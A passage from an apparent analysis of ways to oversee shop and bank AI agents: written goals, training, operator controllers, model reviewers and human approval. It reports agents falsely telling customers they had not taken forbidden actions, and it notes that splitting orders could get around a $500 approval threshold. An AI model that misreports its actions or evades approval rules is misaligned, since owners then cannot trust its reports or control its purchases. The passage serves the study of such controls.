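The argument for having the user write the goal is that the goal belongs to the user. A shop owner, for example, knows whether the agent should maximise this month's profit or build up a base of regular customers, and can change the goal without asking anyone. Written goals are also easy to read and correct, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue. But a written goal does not guarantee that the agent will obey it, and it does little to protect other people if the owner's goal is to cheat them.

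Training can protect those people, because a developer can teach the model to refuse fraud whatever the user writes. It also helps when users don't think to forbid something, and it still works after a bad summary. But the developer can't know each shop's rules, and users can't inspect or edit what the developer has trained. If a few companies train most of the models, they make these decisions for everyone, and a mistake in training affects every shop at once.

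The operator's controller can block a sale whatever the model proposes, and it records what the agent actually did. That record matters because agents can misreport their actions. In an exploratory analysis of the bank experiment, Huyut found that in 26% of violations the agent told the customer it had not taken the forbidden action, so anyone who read only the conversation would have thought it had refused.

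A controller is less flexible because it can enforce only what someone has managed to specify. Using a model as the checker partly solves this. In Huyut's test, the reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests. It didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, probably because it miscounted the days just as the agent had. Ordinary code could count them correctly. Operator control may also put the software firm's interests before the owner's. A firm that earns a commission on every sale has little reason to block sales that lose the owner money.

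Approval by a person is the best way to handle cases nobody foresaw. The owner can decide whether a free tea towel counts as a discount, and someone identifiable is responsible for the answer. But approval takes time and attention. If 40 customers a day ask for a lower price, the owner faces 1,200 decisions in a month, or 20 hours of work at a minute each. Automation bias becomes more likely as the requests pile up, and an owner who sees only the agent's own account of a sale may approve something quite different from what the agent does.

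Requiring approval only for important steps would save most of that time, but someone has to define "important" in advance. If the scaffold requires approval only for orders over $500, for example, the agent could place ten $100 orders without the owner's approval.
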